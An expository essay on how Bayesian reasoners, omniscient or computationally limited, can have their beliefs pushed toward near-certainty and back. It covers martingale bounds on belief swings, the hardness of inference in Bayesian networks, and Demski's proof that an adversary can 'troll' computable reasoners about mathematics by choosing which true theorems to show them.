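# Can limited Bayesian reasoners be driven to near-certainty and back?

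## Degrees of belief, and what changes when the reasoner cannot compute everything

Bayesian reasoning is a method for revising degrees of belief as evidence comes in. The reasoner gives each claim a probability between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), and updates it using a fixed rule, called Bayes' rule, whenever it learns something. Philosophers treat the method as a theory of how a rational person should think, and statisticians use it to analyse data. Both have reason to ask how far a long run of evidence can push such a reasoner towards certainty, and whether opposing evidence will always bring it back. The answers depend largely on whether the reasoner can work out everything that follows from what it already believes.

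### Bayes' rule in odds form

The probability a reasoner gives a claim before taking in some evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule is then a single multiplication:

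posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence, P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the corresponding one for not-H cancels P(E).

Suppose a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and a reasoner starts at even odds between the two. Each head has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the heads-heavy coin, so ten heads raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability of about 0.999. Each tail has a ratio of one half, so ten tails bring the odds back to even. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, but they must be independent given the coin's bias, which means that once we know the bias, one toss carries no information about another. Ten reports of the same head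 would justify odds of only 2 to 1.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base 2, each head adds 1 to the log-odds and each tail subtracts 1, so the reasoner goes from 0 to 10 and back. The same steps are unequal on the probability scale, where the first head moves the reasoner from 0.5 to 0.667 and the tenth only from 0.998 to 0.999. Near-certainty therefore takes few tosses. Twenty heads are enough for odds of more than a million to one. Returning to even odds takes as many tails as there were heads, because each toss has the same strength. A swing is a rise above a high threshold followed by a fall below a low one, or the reverse. With thresholds of 0.99 and 0.01, seven heads and then fourteen tails are enough to produce one.

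Ten heads, or even ten million, cannot produce certainty. Certainty means infinite odds, and multiplying finite odds by a finite number of finite ratios always gives finite odds. Only perfect evidence, which could not have occurred if the claim were false, can raise the reasoner's probability to 1. A claim with probability 1 then keeps it after any evidence the reasoner thought possible. Similarly, prior odds of zero remain zero when multiplied by any finite number. Bayes' rule can undo a belief of 0.999999 but not a belief of 1, which matters for machines that store few digits, because they can round the first to the second.

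### Logical omniscience

The coin example took for granted that the reasoner could do the sums, as standard Bayesian theory always does. A standard Bayesian is logically omniscient, which means that it already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. This follows from the probability axioms, because whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is provable, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of that digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it hasn't calculated any digits of π.

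Such a reasoner therefore learns nothing from a proof. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains this in *Bayesianism in Math* (2021) using possible mathematical worlds. If all the worlds obey the same axioms, a theorem of those axioms is true in every one of them and gets probability 1, so learning it changes no other probability. In odds form, the theorem was certain to hold whether or not H is true, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Shalizi looks for ways out and finds none that help. Restricting the reasoner to events that are easy to deduce from the axioms fails because each of those events still has probability 0 or 1. Weakening the axioms of probability to cover only finite combinations of events fails because every proof is finite. He concludes that the Bayesian agent is a "very, very bad formalization of a human mathematician".

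Human mathematicians learn from proofs. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. They ask how much the result should have raised it, which standard probability theory does not specify. Even a finished proof leaves room for doubt. David Hume observed that a mathematician trusts a new proof a little more each time he goes over it, and more still when his friends approve.

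Garrabrant and colleagues trace this complaint back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed a weaker standard of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed another in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). His "realistic personalism" lets a person give a non-zero probability to anything they do not know to be false, and he uses "know" very strictly. Someone can know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the inference, yet still not know q because they have never put the two together. On that view, drawing the inference can change a person's probabilities even when they have received no new information from outside.

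The philosopher David Corfield's *Bayesianism in Mathematics* (2001) makes the fullest case for dropping the assumption of omniscience in mathematics. It builds on the work of George Pólya, a mathematician who thought mathematics was the perfect place to study plausible reasoning. Mathematicians need such reasoning only because they are not omniscient. If they were, Corfield points out, anyone who gave even odds to the consistency of the usual axioms of set theory would have had to give Fermat's Last Theorem at least even odds too, decades before Andrew Wiles proved it. They could also have checked whether each lemma was true before working on it. Similarly, it is reasonable to prefer a bet that the trillionth digit of π lies between 0 and 8 to a bet, at the same odds, that it is 9. But if the digit is 9, the omniscient standard makes that preference irrational.

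Defenders of logical omniscience usually reply with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. A person who offers different odds on two logically equivalent sentences is open to one. Corfield's answer seems right. The bookmaker wins only by knowing something the bettor does not, which does not prove the bettor irrational, since a better-informed bookmaker also wins bets on physics or the date of the next election. A person who bets on a sum with a calculator within reach can be criticised, but Corfield, following Hacking, calls the fault a failure to pursue one's own interests. Easy calculations are worth doing for the same reason that easy observations are. He adds that omniscience demands an unreasonable amount of reasoning, yet does not require people to look at their socks before betting on the colour.

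Logical omniscience is easier to drop than to replace. Corfield reads the physicist Edwin Jaynes as suggesting that two equivalent statements need equal probabilities only once somebody has established the equivalence. Suppose a person gives 0.6 to "91 is prime". Once she sees that 7 × 13 = 91 would rule this out, she must give that product no more than 0.4, and when she does the multiplication she must abandon the 0.6. Until she sees that connection, the weaker rule places no constraint on her. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open how to assign probabilities while an implication is suspected but unproven, which is when a mathematician needs them. Shalizi similarly complains that Corfield's later book gives up omniscience without saying what formalism should replace standard probability theory. Neither objection justifies keeping omniscience, but they show how much of the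 formal theory is lost without it.

One attempted replacement, in MacFie's (2017) *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, defines a degree of belief conditional on the computing resources available, so that getting more time is like getting more data. MacFie takes an example from Kurt Gödel, the proposition that for every n there is a non-zero digit between the n-th and the n²-th decimal digits of π. Gödel held that its probability converges towards 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. George Boolos, commenting on this, wondered whether it makes sense to ask at which n the probability passes 0.999. That kind of question has an exact answer for the coin (ten heads), but there is no agreed likelihood ratio to multiply by for the digits of π.

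### Why exact updating is out of reach

Limited computing power constrains a Bayesian reasoner even on questions outside mathematics. Researchers often represent the many linked uncertainties in a practical problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity, arrows showing which quantities depend directly on which, and a table of conditional probabilities at each node. Updating means computing the probability of some nodes given the observed values of others. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that this is NP-hard in general, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No one knows a fast method for the hardest of those problems, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

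*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) gives the idea behind the proof, which is to encode a logical formula in a network. The formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Each variable becomes a node set by a fair coin flip, further nodes compute the parts of the formula, and a final node F is true exactly when the whole formula is true. The probability of F is therefore above zero if and only if some assignment of values to the variables makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a hard problem, so anyone who could always compute the probability of F could solve it.

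Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that even estimating a probability with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard in general. An estimate guaranteed to lie within some factor of the truth must be exactly 0 when the truth is 0, so it reveals whether the formula has a solution. For estimates guaranteed to lie within a fixed distance of the truth, *Probabilistic Inference*, a section of an AI textbook, says that guaranteeing an error smaller than 0.5 is NP-hard in general, whereas always answering "one half" guarantees an error of at most 0.5 without any computation.

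The network with the hidden puzzle shows why. Suppose a program could estimate, with an error below 0.5, the probability that the first letter is true given that F is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability is above zero, so some solution has that letter true. If the estimate is lower, some solution has it false. The program can fix the letter at that value and repeat the process for the next one. After the last letter, it will have found a solution if the formula has one. Huggins explains that randomised methods do no better in the worst case unless two classes of problem that theorists believe to be different are the same.

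These are worst cases, and updating is easier in many real networks. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, notes that exact updating becomes feasible when the network is close enough to a tree in shape and each node has few possible values. Dagum and Luby themselves found a fast randomised method in 1997 for networks without extreme conditional probabilities, and Huggins concludes that near-deterministic links cause the difficulty. This is a problem for a reasoner about mathematics, where every link is deterministic, as when the definition of π determines its trillionth digit.

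### Theorems, anti-theorems and undecidable sentences

A computer with enough time can always finish a satisfiability problem, but some searches in arithmetic never end. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and the next number has it whenever a given number does, then every number has it. A sentence that PA proves, such as "there are infinitely many primes", is a theorem. A sentence that PA refutes, such as "91 is prime", is an anti-theorem. Gödel showed that, provided PA proves no falsehoods, some sentences are neither. One of these undecidable sentences encodes the claim that PA is free of contradiction.

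A program can list the theorems of PA forever. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, as does the negation of every anti-theorem, but neither an undecidable sentence nor its negation ever appears, and no general method can identify the undecidable sentences in advance. This rules out logical omniscience for any machine, however fast. Suppose a computable reasoner, one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy, gave probability 1 to every theorem and 0 to every anti-theorem. Calculating each probability to within a quarter would then give a program that always halts, answers "yes" to every theorem and answers "no" to every anti-theorem. Logicians have proved that no such program exists. A computable reasoner must therefore be less than certain of some theorems, and it can learn from their proofs.

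This matters most for undecidable sentences, because no proof ever settles them. Bets on them never pay out either, which is partly why MacFie keeps to decidable problems. For Shalizi's ideal Bayesian, an undecidable sentence is true in some mathematical worlds and false in others, so it can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 that no theorem will ever change. But theorems can change the probability assigned by a reasoner who learns from proofs, and for some such reasoners, a well-chosen series of true theorems can drive it up and down without limit. The reasoner can't solve this by becoming certain. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it a mark of good reasoning to hold no extreme belief about a mathematical fact without a basis in proof, and a reasoner that assigned a probability of 0 or 1 would be unable to respond if it later adopted an axiom that supported the opposite conclusion.

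If a claim will never be settled outright, can true evidence push belief in it past every threshold short of 1, or only up to some ceiling? Does belief come back down when later evidence counts against the claim? And does more computation help, given that a reasoner that computes more also finds more theorems, each of which may change its belief again?

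## Exact Bayesians: large swings are possible but must be improbable

True evidence can take even a logically omniscient reasoner from near-certainty to near-disbelief and back. Seven heads followed by fourteen tails produced such a swing in the coin example. But before the first toss, the reasoner must think such a swing very unlikely, and probability theory sets an exact upper limit on its probability.

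### Expected changes of mind

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value, given all that is known so far, equals its present value. The wealth of a gambler who makes only fair bets is one example, and a Bayesian's posterior is another. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim H the probability P(H) and is about to see exactly one of several possible pieces of evidence, E₁, E₂ and so on. To find its expected posterior, we weight each possible posterior by the probability of the evidence that would produce it:

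Σ P(Eᵢ) × P(H | Eᵢ) = Σ P(H and Eᵢ) = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the Eᵢ will occur, so the probabilities of H being true together with each Eᵢ add up to the probability of H.

In the coin example, a reasoner who has seen one head gives the heads-heavy coin a probability of 2/3, and therefore gives another head a probability of 5/9. Another head would raise its belief to 4/5, and a tail would return it to 1/2. Its expected belief after the next flip is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as its current belief.

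A Bayesian may be sure that its belief will change, but it cannot expect the belief to rise or fall on average. If it expected to be more confident tomorrow, it should already be more confident today. A small rise can be probable only if an improbable large fall balances it, as is usual for someone who is already 99.9% sure. Economists have used this property to build a test for excessive changes of mind.

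### The chance of one large change

The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, turns the averaging argument into a limit on large changes. Suppose the reasoner's belief in H is now p, and that some further evidence Y would raise it to q. One way for H to be true is for Y to occur and H to be true as well, and the reasoner gives this combination a probability of P(Y) × q. It cannot exceed p, the probability of H as a whole. Therefore

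P(Y) ≤ p/q

For a fall from p to q, the same argument applied to not-H gives

P(Y) ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − q)

A reasoner at 50% can thus give itself up to a 50.5% chance of reaching 99%. Once there, it must put its chance of ever falling back to 50% at no more than 2%, and its chance of ever falling to 1% at no more than 1 in 99. These limits hold for any number of observations because Davis extends the argument from one piece of evidence to all the sequences of observations that would bring belief to q or beyond. He cuts off each sequence at the first point where this happens and treats them all as a single event. The observations need not be independent.

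His own example is a random walk. A person on a line takes steps of one unit, each equally likely to go left or right, until she reaches a barrier at 0 or 50. Let H be the claim that she will reach 0 first. The probability of H is 98% when she stands at 1 and 2% when she stands at 49. If she wanders from 1 to 49 and back, anyone who follows her progress and reasons correctly will go from 98% confidence in H to 2% and back.

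But she will probably not wander that far. From 1, where the belief is 98%, her chance of reaching 49 before she hits the barrier at 0 is 1 in 49, which is exactly the limit (1 − 0.98)/(1 − 0.02). The return is equally unlikely, so the chance of going there and back is 1 in 2,401.

In the coin example, a reasoner who starts at even odds has about a 1 in 254 chance of going above 99% and later below 1%, counting every sequence of heads and tails that would take it there. The chance of getting seven heads followed by fourteen tails is less than one in a million.

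### Repeated swings

To limit the chance of several changes in a row, Davis multiplies the limits for the separate changes. He then asks which starting point makes the product largest. Take a rise of size α followed by a fall of the same size, with r for the belief at the top. The limit for the pair is

(r − α)/r × (1 − r)/(1 − r + α)

This is largest when r = (1 + α)/2, so that the belief moves between two points at equal distances from one half. For any even number n of alternating changes of size at least α, the exact maximum probability is then

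((1 − α)/(1 + α))ⁿ

A trip from 5% to 95% and back consists of two changes of size 0.9. Each contributes 0.1/1.9, or 1/19, so the reasoner can give the whole trip a probability of at most 1 in 361. Two such trips have a probability of at most 1 in 130,321. The maximum falls quickly as the swings get wider:

| Belief moves between | Up and back once | Up and back twice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 1 in 9 | 1 in 81 |
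| 5% and 95% | 1 in 361 | 1 in 130,321 |
| 1% and 99% | 1 in 9,801 | 1 in about 96 million |

A reasoner who starts at 50% can assign up to a 1 in 36 chance to reaching 95% and then falling to 5%. That is ten times the maximum chance of rising from 5% to 95% and falling back, because the first rise is much less surprising from 50%, but it is still unlikely.

Davis constructs processes that reach these maxima, so they cannot be lowered. Swings are most probable when every failed swing ends in certainty. At each turning point in these processes, the next evidence either moves belief to the opposite turning point or settles the question permanently. For example, a belief at 5% either jumps to 95% or drops to zero. The random walk has the same structure, and its barriers are where the question is settled.

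The limit holds when each change is counted from the belief at which the last one ended. Davis's definition allows the first change to start from any earlier belief, picked with hindsight, and his maximum can then be exceeded. For a single rise of size α, he gives a maximum probability of 1 − α. Suppose a belief of 0.5 moves to 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise to 0.25. From 0.25, it moves to 0.75 with probability 1/3 and otherwise to 0. The probability of a rise of at least 0.5 from some earlier level is 1/3 + 2/9, or 5/9, which exceeds his maximum of 1/2. Fixed thresholds such as 5% and 95% avoid this problem, and the figures in the table hold for them.

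### Crossings of a fixed band

Mathematicians had studied swings between fixed thresholds long before. Joseph Doob, who made the first systematic studies of martingales, called a passage from below a lower level a to above a higher level b an upcrossing. For a martingale that never goes below zero, such as a posterior, a form of the inequality in Doob (1961), *Notes on Martingale Theory*, limits the average number of upcrossings:

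expected number of upcrossings ≤ a/(b − a)

For a band from 5% to 95%, this is 0.05/0.9, or 1 in 18.

*Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales* (Leike and Hutter, 2018) explains the inequality with a betting strategy. A ticket pays 1 if H is true, and its price is always the reasoner's current belief in H. A trader buys one ticket when the price falls to 0.05 or lower, sells it when the price reaches 0.95, and repeats. Each upcrossing earns at least 0.90. Because the price is a martingale, the trader's expected profit is zero, so expected losses equal expected gains. The trader can lose only on the last ticket, if its price never reaches 0.95 after purchase, and that ticket cost at most 0.05. The expected number of upcrossings times 0.90 is therefore at most 0.05.

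Doob's inequality implies that the expected number of times a belief crosses a band is finite, however long the future, so the probability of infinitely many crossings is zero. Because this holds for every band, however narrow, the reasoner must be certain that its belief will eventually settle. It need not settle at 0 or 1. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes someone who watches tosses to learn a coin's bias and also whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. If the tosses carry no information about the denomination, belief about it stays where it began.

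Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the probability of at least k upcrossings is at most (a/b)ᵏ. This limits how likely two or three upcrossings are, which is hard to judge from an average. For the band from 5% to 95%, the limit is 1/19 for at least one upcrossing and 1/361 for at least two, and each further upcrossing divides it by 19.

Davis's method lowers the maximum probability of two upcrossings to 1 in 6,859 because it also accounts for the improbability of the fall between them. Dubins' inequality covers any martingale that never goes below zero, including ones with no ceiling, such as the wealth of a gambler who cannot borrow but can win without limit. Leike and Hutter note that a fall in such a martingale can be made almost certain, so requiring one between upcrossings barely reduces their probability. A belief cannot rise above 1, which makes large falls from near 1 improbable too.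 In 1972 Dubins published a similar result for quantities with both a floor and a ceiling, so Davis's contribution was mainly an elementary proof.

Doob's inequality cannot be improved in general. McDonald (1977) showed this in *On Upcrossing Probabilities* for submartingales, the wider class of processes whose expected next value is never below the present one. For beliefs, Leike and Hutter also show that the expected number of alternating changes of size α is at most 1/α. A reasoner can therefore expect at most ten alternating changes of ten percentage points each, even if evidence keeps arriving forever.

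### Small swings that never stop

These results rule out endless swings of a fixed size but allow endless swings that keep shrinking. Leike and Hutter construct examples with two hypotheses, P and Q, about the source of a data stream. P is true, and the data never become completely predictable. The likelihood ratio is the probability Q gave to the data so far divided by the probability P gave to them. It starts at 1 and is a martingale under P. Leike and Hutter choose Q so that the ratio keeps crossing 1, in shrinking swings whose sizes are set in advance.

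When the ratio is 1 − f, a little below 1, it will eventually either rise to 1 + f or fall to 0. Because the ratio behaves like a fair bet, the chance that it rises is (1 − f)/(1 + f), which is at least 1 − 2f. When the ratio is above 1, every uncertain symbol gives it at least an even chance of falling back to just below 1, so it eventually does, and a swing can fail only on the rise. If f is 0.05 for the first swing and halves each time, the chances of failure add up to at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, or 0.2. The ratio therefore keeps crossing 1 forever with a probability of at least 80%.

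The sizes must shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Leike and Hutter prove that if the sum is infinite, as it is for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of completing the whole schedule is zero.

For a Bayesian who starts at even odds between P and Q, the oscillation is harmless. When the ratio moves from 0.95 to 1.05, the Bayesian's belief in Q rises only from 48.7% to 51.2%, and later moves are smaller. The oscillation is a nuisance for a method that has to choose one of the two, such as minimum description length. This method picks the model that gives the shortest total code for the model and the data together, and the code for the data is shorter under a model that makes them more probable. If P and Q are equally complex, the method prefers Q whenever the ratio is above 1 and P whenever it is below. It may therefore keep switching forever, even though the list contains only two models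 and one of them is true.

Earlier results show that the predictions of minimum description length still converge to those of the true source when it chooses from a countable list of models. The problem Leike and Hutter found is therefore mainly practical, since the user must keep replacing the model that makes the predictions. The endless changes come from turning a belief near 50% into a choice between two options. Someone who acts on whether a belief is above or below a threshold may keep reversing the action long after the belief has stopped moving noticeably.

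### Whether opposing evidence restores belief

The bounds limit the advance probability that belief will return from near-certainty. Once contrary evidence has arrived, whether belief returns depends on how many hypotheses there are.

Suppose two hypotheses cover every possibility and the evidence is independent given each of them. Then observations with likelihood ratios of r and 1/r always cancel, in either order, as heads and tails did in the coin example. This is true however long the reasoner has been near certainty.

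With three hypotheses this can fail. Suppose a car won't start. The owner gives a flat battery a probability of 1/2, a faulty starter motor 1/4 and an empty tank 1/4. She turns the key and hears nothing (evidence E), which has a probability of 0.8 with a flat battery, 0.4 with a faulty starter and 0 with an empty tank, since the engine would then turn over. She also learns that no one has refuelled the car for weeks (evidence F), which has a probability of 0.1 with a flat battery or a faulty starter and 0.7 with an empty tank. E and F are independent given the fault.

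| Fault | Prior | After E alone | After F alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat battery | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Faulty starter | 25% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Empty tank | 25% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

Learning F after E leaves the probability of a flat battery at 80%, even though E alone multiplies the odds of a flat battery by 4 and F alone divides them by 4. F alone makes a flat battery less likely only because it makes an empty tank more likely, and the silence has already ruled out an empty tank. F is equally probable under the two remaining faults, so it doesn't change their relative odds.

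The order of the evidence still doesn't affect the owner's final belief. If she learns F first, the probability of a flat battery drops to 20%, and the silence then raises it to 80%, multiplying its odds by 16 instead of 4. The order does affect the strength of each piece of evidence, because "not a flat battery" covers two faults whose relative probabilities shift as she learns more. A likelihood ratio against a group of alternatives is valid only for their current relative probabilities.

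Evidence that favours a faulty starter over a flat battery, such as bright headlights, would lower the owner's belief in a flat battery. More evidence for an empty tank would not, because she gave silence a probability of exactly zero if the tank was empty. If she had given it a probability of 1 in 1,000, one piece of evidence like F would leave her belief in a flat battery at just under 80%, but four independent pieces would lower it to about 36%. Contrary evidence can therefore lower an exact Bayesian's belief only if it favours a rival hypothesis that still has some probability, and far more of it may be needed than seemed necessary at the start.

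### When someone else controls the evidence

All the limits on swings use the reasoner's own probabilities, so they restrict what it can expect to see but not the evidence it actually gets from the world or another person.

Part of this protection also holds in the actual world. If H is true and the evidence follows the probabilities that H assigns, the chance that the odds of H ever fall to 1/k of their starting value is at most 1/k. For example, a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time has a 1 in 128 chance of ever showing seven more tails than heads. The proof applies the limit on upward moves to the likelihood ratio against H, which is a martingale starting at 1 when H is true. The guarantee fails if no hypothesis on the reasoner's list describes the evidence correctly, or if someone is choosing the evidence to mislead.

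Suppose a machine that prints binary digits is either sound or faulty. A sound machine prints 0 and 1 at random for ever. A faulty one does the same until it jams, and then prints only zeros. It has a 1 in 100 chance of jamming before each digit. A reasoner starts out 50% confident that the machine is faulty. Each 1 proves that the machine has not jammed yet. If the 300th digit is a 1, the reasoner's belief that the machine is faulty is 4.7%, because a faulty machine has only a 4.9% chance of lasting that long. If the next sixteen digits are all zeros, its belief rises above 95%, because a sound machine would rarely print so many in a row. If the digit after that is a 1, its belief falls back to about 4%.

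Someone who secretly controls the digits can repeat this forever. The runs of zeros must get longer, because each 1 is stronger evidence than the last that the machine is sound. After 3,000 digits, it takes about 55 zeros to push the reasoner back above 95%. The reasoner updates perfectly every time. Before the first digit, it correctly calculated that repeated swings of this size were extremely improbable, but it assumed that the digits came from one of two kinds of machine and did not consider that a person might be choosing them.

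Belot uses a problem of the same type to criticise Bayesianism. The reasoner sees the digits of an infinite binary sequence one by one and has to judge whether they encode a rational number. Belot shows that for any Bayesian there is a rich infinite family of sequences that would prevent its belief from converging to the truth. Yet the Bayesian must give probability zero to failing in this way. He sees this as a kind of compulsory arrogance, because it requires such confidence in success even on problems where failure is typical.

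The reasoners that fare worst are in one respect the most flexible. Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* that Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if, whatever the reasoner has seen so far, some continuation would bring its belief to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. This protects the reasoner from getting stuck, because strong enough opposing evidence is always possible. But an adversary who controls what the reasoner sees can alternate between the two kinds of continuation and keep its belief from ever settling at 0 or 1.

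The philosopher Brian Skyrms had already explained why a Bayesian should believe that the real sequence is not one of those on which it fails. The probabilities are the Bayesian's own degrees of belief, so it does believe this. That seems right about what the reasoner is committed to, but it offers no reassurance to anyone else. Zaffora Blando agrees that the theorem provides no external guarantee that the reasoner will reach the truth.

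*Bayesian Humility* (2022) offers another reply, that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who drop countable additivity, the axiom that lets a reasoner add up the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events. Without this axiom, a Bayesian need not be confident that its beliefs will converge to the truth in the infinite long run. Davis's limits for any fixed number of observations still hold, because they need only finite sums. The adversary's strategy also still works, because it needs only a finite run of digits for each swing.

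## Reasoners about mathematics who can be driven anywhere by true theorems

The person who controlled the digit-printing machine could choose which digits appeared. An adversary can't choose which sentences are theorems, but can choose which theorems to show a reasoner and in what order. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) proves that this is enough to manipulate any reasoner that applies Bayes' rule to every proof it sees, has probabilities a program can calculate, and meets a few modest conditions. By showing the reasoner only true theorems, the adversary can push its belief in an unsettled sentence as low or as high as they like, then reverse it, and repeat this forever. Demski calls the adversary a troll and the reasoner trollable.

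### Learning an unwelcome consequence

The proof builds on an ordinary reaction to a surprising theorem, which is to trust the axioms behind it less. The axiom of choice says that, given any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to pick one member from each. Most mathematicians accept it. Banach and Tarski showed that, if it is true, one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each as large as the original. Demski points out that learning this may make someone trust the axiom less.

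Suppose a student is 80% confident in the axiom and thinks that, if it is true, there is only a one in four chance that balls can double in this way. She therefore gives 60% to the combination "the axiom is true and balls cannot double". The Banach–Tarski theorem rules that combination out. That leaves 20% for the axiom and 20% against it, so her confidence in the axiom drops to 50%. In general, learning that x implies y removes whatever probability the reasoner gave to x being true and y false. All of that probability was part of its belief in x, so that belief falls unless the reasoner had already ruled the combination out.

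The student's reaction seems fair, since doubling a ball is odd. But the arithmetic is the same for any consequence the reasoner had not foreseen, including one that would have held whether or not x was true.

*The Two-Update Problem, Part 2* considers a reasoner that starts out knowing no logic. It gives every sentence a probability of one half, independently of all the others, and then discards combinations of sentences as its theorem-prover finds them contradictory. Let x be the twin prime conjecture. A proof that x implies "x or y" halves the odds of x, provided the reasoner has not yet met a proof involving "x or y". A proof that "x and y" implies x doubles them, provided it has not yet met a proof involving "x and y". Both proofs are trivial, and there are infinitely many sentences to use as y. The probability of x can therefore settle only at 0 or 1, and if nobody ever proves or refutes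 x, the order of the search can determine which.

A reasoner that understood "or" and "and" would learn nothing from these two proofs. It would still be trollable, because the troll can switch to theorems that take more than elementary logic to recognise.

### How the troll halves and doubles the odds

Demski gives the result in two versions and credits the simpler one mainly to Scott Garrabrant. The reasoner must be computable and meet two other conditions. First, it must be propositionally coherent, which means that its probabilities respect every connection that follows from the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if-then" alone. For example, it gives "x or not x" a probability of 1, and it gives "x, and x implies t" the same probability as "x and t". A program can check any such connection by going through the possible combinations of true and false, so a computable reasoner can meet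 this condition in full. Second, it must never give a theorem a probability of zero, because updating on the proof by Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero.

The troll needs a theorem t that the reasoner considers at most 50% probable if x is true. One always exists, because no program that always halts can answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every anti-theorem. Logicians call the two sets recursively inseparable. This is a stronger fact than that no such program can pick out exactly the theorems, since here the program may give either answer for undecidable sentences. The proof needs the stronger fact because the reasoner must also assign probabilities to undecidable sentences.

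To see why no such program exists, suppose there were one. Gödel's methods produce a sentence q that PA proves equivalent to "the program does not answer 'yes' to q". If the program answers "yes", PA can prove that it does by following the finite calculation. PA then refutes q, so the right answer was "no". If the program answers "no", PA can prove that too, and therefore proves q, so the right answer was "yes".

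Suppose that, given x, the reasoner considered every theorem at least 75% probable. Every anti-theorem is logically equivalent to the negation of a theorem, so the reasoner would consider each anti-theorem at most 25% probable. A program could then separate theorems from anti-theorems by calculating P(s | x) for any sentence s to within ten percentage points and answering "yes" if the result was above one half and "no" otherwise. No program can separate them, so the reasoner must give some theorem less than 75%. Repeating the argument with that theorem given alongside x yields a second theorem, and repeating it with both given yields a third. The conjunction of the three is a theorem t with a probability of less than 0.75³, or about 42%, given x. Demski uses a cutoff of one half directly. The margin used here covers a case he passes over, in which a probability is exactly one half and a program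 that can only approximate it can't determine whether it is above or below the cutoff.

The troll doesn't show the reasoner t. It shows "x implies t", which is also a theorem, because anything implies a theorem. In logic, "x implies t" is automatically true when x is false. When x is true, it is true only if t is. The likelihood ratio of this evidence is therefore P(t | x) divided by 1, and the new odds are

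P(x | x implies t) / P(not-x | x implies t) = P(t | x) × P(x) / P(not-x)

Since P(t | x) is at most one half, the odds of x fall by at least half. For example, let P(x) and P(t | x) both be 1/2. The reasoner gives 1/4 to "x and t", 1/4 to "x and not t", and 1/2 to "not x". The theorem eliminates "x and not t". That leaves 1/4 for x and 1/2 for "not x", so P(x) falls to 1/3.

To raise belief in x, the troll uses the same method on x's negation. It finds an anti-theorem c that the reasoner considers at least 50% probable if x is false, and shows the reasoner "c implies x". This is a theorem because PA disproves c, and so proves that c implies any statement. For example, PA proves "if 91 is prime, there are infinitely many twin primes". "c implies x" is always true if x is true, but if x is false, it is true only if c is false, which the reasoner considers at most 50% probable in that case.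 Learning the theorem therefore at least doubles the reasoner's odds of x.

After either kind of update, the reasoner is still computable and propositionally coherent, and it still gives every theorem nonzero probability. There must then be another theorem that it underestimates, so the troll can repeat the step. The troll needs no mathematical insight to find one, because it can list the theorems of PA one by one and calculate the probability the reasoner assigns to each until it finds one that is low enough.

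The troll must avoid proving "x implies t" to a reasoner that gives "x and t" a probability of exactly zero, because this would send the reasoner's belief in x to zero, and no later theorem could raise it again. Demski's two conditions allow this when x is undecidable. But a reasoner that gives positive probability to every sentence free of propositional contradiction, which seems the more open-minded policy, never reaches zero on an undecidable sentence, so the troll can move its belief in that sentence up and down for ever.

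### Why the limits on swings do not prevent this

Ten halvings take a reasoner from even odds to 1 to 1,024. Twenty doublings then take it to 1,024 to 1. According to the limits on swings, it must have considered such a journey improbable, and it did. Suppose that each theorem exactly halves or doubles the odds. If x is false, the reasoner was sure of the ten halving theorems and gave the twenty doubling theorems a joint probability of 1 in 2²⁰. If x is true, it gave the ten a joint probability of 1 in 2¹⁰ and was sure of the twenty. Its probability for all thirty was therefore

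½ × 1/2²⁰ + ½ × 1/2¹⁰ ≈ 1/2,046

This is exactly the maximum that Davis's limits allow for a fall and a rise of these sizes. The troll can continue for as long as it likes:

| Theorems shown | Odds of x | Belief in x | Probability the reasoner had given to the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 that halve | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% | about 1 in 2 |
| 20 more that double | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | about 1 in 2,046 |
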